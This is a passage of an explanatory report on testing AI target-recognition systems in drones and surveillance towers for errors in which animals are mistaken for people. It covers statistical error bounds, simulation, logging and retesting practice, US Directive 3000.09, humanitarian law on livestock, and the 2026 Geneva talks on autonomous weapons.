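The results should include false alarms per animal encounter and per hour, because either rate can mislead on its own. If a system raises a false alarm in 2% of encounters, it would produce about one false alarm a night beside a pasture with 50 encounters in a ten-hour night. At a fence with five encounters a night, it would produce about one every ten nights. Guards can use the hourly rate to estimate their workload at one site, but that rate would look excellent during any week when the cattle were elsewhere. The rate per encounter is easier to apply to a new site if the animals there are similar.

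### How many clean encounters are enough

If a system makes no errors in a test, its true error rate could still be above zero. Let p be the true rate per encounter. The chance of n independent encounters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After 300 error-free encounters, testers can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free encounters.

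The tower in the border example would have to mislabel no more than about one animal in 1,000 for nine in ten of its alerts to be correct. A test of 300 animals with no errors would be far too small to show that its error rate is that low.

The bound rises if the system makes errors.

| Errors in the test | Upper bound | With 300 encounters | With 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
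| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Requiring 3,000 encounters without an error would also reject some good systems. Software that mislabels one animal in 3,000 has a third of the error rate that the 0.1% limit allows, yet it would make at least one error in 63% of such tests. A longer test of about 7,800 encounters could allow up to three errors and still keep the bound within 0.1%, and the same software would pass it about 74% of the time.

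The formula assumes that the encounters are independent. If 300 encounters come from ten sites with 30 each, and results at the same site have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 77, independent encounters. The bound is then 3.9% instead of 1%. Filming the same dog 300 times would give an even higher bound.

The same rule applies to false alarms over time. If a system produces none in T hours, the upper bound on its rate is 3/T per hour, so showing that it produces fewer than one false alarm a week takes three weeks without one.

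### Simulation

Developers can simulate situations that a field crew might wait years to film, such as a dog standing on its hind legs in fog beside a sun-warmed wall. They can also change one condition at a time. If the detector labels a simulated goat a "person" whenever the camera rises above 80 metres, the field team can check for the same error by filming real goats from above that height.

But simulated encounters can't establish the error rate in the real world. A million of them without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at three in a million, but only for simulated animals seen through a simulated camera. More simulated encounters would make that figure more precise without showing whether real fur, mud and sensor noise have the same effect as simulated ones. Detectors trained on BIRDSAI's simulated savanna similarly scored much worse on real video than detectors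 trained on real footage.

The overall error rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that software will mislabel 20% of dogs sitting upright and 0.1% of all other animals. If sitting dogs make up 1% of encounters, the overall error rate is 0.3%. If they make up 10%, it is 2.1%. Someone has to observe the actual site to find out which share of encounters is closer to the truth.

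### Current test practice

The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides free, open-source tools for testing image classifiers and object detectors. One of them, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters test images to imitate changes in the sensor or the conditions. A tester could use it to see whether a detector labels a dog as a "person" when the dog's image gets smaller. Another, DataEval, checks for duplicate images, labelling problems and differences between datasets. It could help a tester check whether training footage has leaked into the test, though neither tool can supply the missing footage of dogs.

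*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021) evaluates whether SPOTR, recognition software for small drones, could help special forces teams find weapons, people and vehicles. Clark, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, validated a simulation, tested the software in it and then ran live tests in three zones. He measured the software's accuracy, its range and the number of objects it detected. Using both simulated and live tests makes it possible to compare the software's performance in each, but a test for animal errors would also need animals in the scenes and a count of the labels they received.

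In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry set a test that required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls, according to Hindustan Times. A drone could pass even if it would also have locked on to a cow. To measure false positives, the ministry would have to run some trials with no valid target in view.

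Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military tests similarly don't check whether software recognises the red cross, the red crescent and other protected emblems, because these emblems "appear to be absent" from training sets or the models treat them as background. The article infers this from the kind of battlefield data developers use and does not report an inspection of the datasets. It proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present.

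Animals may also be left unlabeled in training data, because developers who collect pictures of tanks and soldiers have little reason to label the goats behind them. A pass/fail test like the one for emblems could require the software to recommend no strike when only animals are in view. It would be harder to design, because a goat's shape, unlike a red cross's, can change from frame to frame.

### Logs and cause codes

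Even a good test covers only some of the places and animals a system will encounter, so operators need to keep counting errors after deployment. A useful log entry contains the original image, the label and its score, the software version and threshold, and the cause once someone has confirmed it. Without the image, developers can't add the mistake to the next round of training.

The list of causes should include "animal", ideally with the species. It should also separate "checked, cause not found" from "nobody checked". The Border Patrol had an "animal" code in 2005, but its sectors differed in how they used the codes for unexplained alerts.

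When many alerts go unchecked, the share caused by animals can be almost impossible to estimate. Suppose a system raises 400 alerts, and agents check 100 and find that animals caused 80. The share for all 400 could be anywhere from 20%, if animals caused none of the other 300, to 95%, if they caused all of them. If the agents had picked the 100 at random, 80% would be a fair estimate, but in practice they probably check the most dangerous-looking alerts first. Always investigating a small random sample of alerts would solve this problem with modest extra work.

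Reviewers should also sample recordings that produced no alert, because a system that mistakes a person for a cow does not raise one. This takes longer, since nearly all the recordings will show nothing of interest.

A one-way attack drone's log is usually destroyed with the aircraft. Developers can run the same recognition software on an unarmed drone that returns, and record what it would have selected as a target. They can then count the mislabelled animals without killing any, though the test flights have to cover the same kind of terrain and include the same final approach as an attack.

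Even the Pentagon may not monitor all its systems in this way. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if the system never stored the images.

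### Retesting after an update

An update that trains software to recognise dogs can make it worse at recognising goats. Suppose the old version mislabels 12 of 2,000 recorded encounters and the new version mislabels nine. If the old version labelled seven of those nine correctly, the update has fixed ten errors and introduced seven. The totals show only a drop of three errors, so testers need to compare the two versions on each encounter.

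Developers can do much of this testing by running the new software on old recordings, which is far cheaper than another season in the field. The method works less well when the software steers the camera or the drone, because a different decision would have produced different pictures. Developers who test on the same recordings after every update will gradually fit the software to those recordings, so an independent tester should withhold some from them.

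Moving a counter-drone system to a new site can matter as much as changing its software. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of these systems, whose main animal problem is birds. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also accept one another's existing test results. This avoids duplicate work, but a system that passed at a desert base could meet thousands of gulls at a coastal one. The rule would then permit another review only if officials treated the gulls as a material change.

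### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from 2023. It does not mention animals. It defines an "unintended engagement" to include any attack that hits people or objects other than those the commander or operator meant to target. An attack on a pig that a drone had labelled a soldier would presumably fit that definition if the pig counts as an object.

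The directive requires realistic testing, including tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Driving animals towards a sensor is one such countermeasure, so testers have a good reason to include it. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. After the first operational tests, developers must test any further changes to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

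None of these requirements includes a number. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't set any. A program could therefore test 300 animal encounters, 3,000 or none, depending on what the officials reviewing it consider realistic.

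Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and they could ask about animals at that point. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including systems that automatically defend bases against incoming objects while an operator supervises. This exemption probably covers many counter-drone weapons, which are also the ones most likely to mistake a bird for a target. The testing requirements still apply to them.

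Another exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds the limits of a "specific target group" unclear. For example, the directive doesn't settle whether drones sent after a formation of tanks may search the area for them one by one if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It does exclude a general class of targets, so a drone told to find any "person" would count as autonomous and need the review.

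The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive also does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a surveillance tower, even one run by the Pentagon. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons that would cover border control or policing.

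CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. CSIS argues that the definition of a weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would matter for animal errors because a mislabelled animal can end up on a target list long before anyone launches a drone.

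### Livestock in the law of war

Humanitarian law has no special rule for an animal that a machine mistakes for a soldier. The most relevant treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts some of the same rules as customary law.

The protocol protects civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective. Lawyers usually treat a farmer's cow as one, but an army's pack mule could be a lawful target because it contributes to military action.

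Article 54 prohibits attacks on livestock, crops, drinking water and other objects that civilians need to survive, when the specific purpose is to deny civilians their food or water. If a drone kills a cow because its software labelled the cow a "person", the attack does not have that purpose, so this rule would rarely apply to a classification error.

The rules on precautions are more useful. They require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to weigh the expected damage to civilians and their property against the military advantage. An honest mistake does not automatically break these rules. But if tests had shown that a drone mistook one goat in ten for a threat, a commander who sent it over a grazed pasture could hardly claim that an attack on the goats was unforeseeable. A poor test result can therefore create a duty to act, which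 may discourage armed forces from testing.

Wild animals have less protection. The protocol's rules on the natural environment cover widespread, long-term and severe damage, and the death of one deer falls far below that threshold.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether they should be binding. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. The group concluded that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, which people can exercise before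 and during the weapon's use.

Under that wording, a commander could exercise some control by choosing the area, time and types of target before launch. Those choices can prevent many errors if the commander knows which animals live in the area and how the software responds to them. The general wording does not specify how much an armed force has to know.

The convention's review conference followed from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

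The countries agreed to two more years of work. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final mandate uses "develop" instead. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

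### Better testing or prohibition

One argument for better testing is that people can measure and reduce animal errors. Developers can add the missing footage, and commanders can keep a drone away from places where it still fails. Human observers also make mistakes, as when Ukrainian soldiers took five pigs for five or six people. Software that had passed a demanding test might make fewer such mistakes than a tired soldier with a thermal camera, and a ban would exclude it along with the bad systems.

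Supporters of autonomy also argue that future wars may be too fast for humans to approve decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a US targeting doctrine from April 2026 that raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems" for this reason. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

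A test result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy can change those conditions. Three thousand error-free encounters with Ukrainian cattle are weak evidence of how a drone will handle camels, or goats that someone deliberately drives towards a position. Better recognition of animals also doesn't solve the more serious problem of distinguishing civilians from soldiers, so a drone that never confused a dog with a person could still attack a farmer.

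The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The UN human rights office says such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. A ban on targeting people would also remove "person" as a target category, which is the label software is most likely to give a dog or a pig by mistake.

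Enforcement is the hardest problem for a ban. Because a self-targeting drone may differ from a permitted one only in its software, inspectors might find the evidence only in the wreckage after a strike, as Hindustan Times notes. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones sells for as little as $249. A government could sign a treaty, keep the prohibited software in storage and load it when a war began, leaving governments that obeyed at a disadvantage.

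This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty alone, but a ban could still have some effect without reliable inspections. Arms makers could not openly sell person-seeking drones to countries that had joined, and those countries' armies could not openly train with them. Soldiers who had never practised with the software would also find it less useful at the start of a war.

Some people oppose fully autonomous weapons now without wanting a permanent ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said during the company's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On that view, better test results could eventually make the weapons acceptable, and could do so fairly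 easily for a weapon that attacks only ships or radars. For a weapon that targets people, testers would have to show that it can recognise a civilian, which they could not establish from any number of encounters in which it correctly identified animals.
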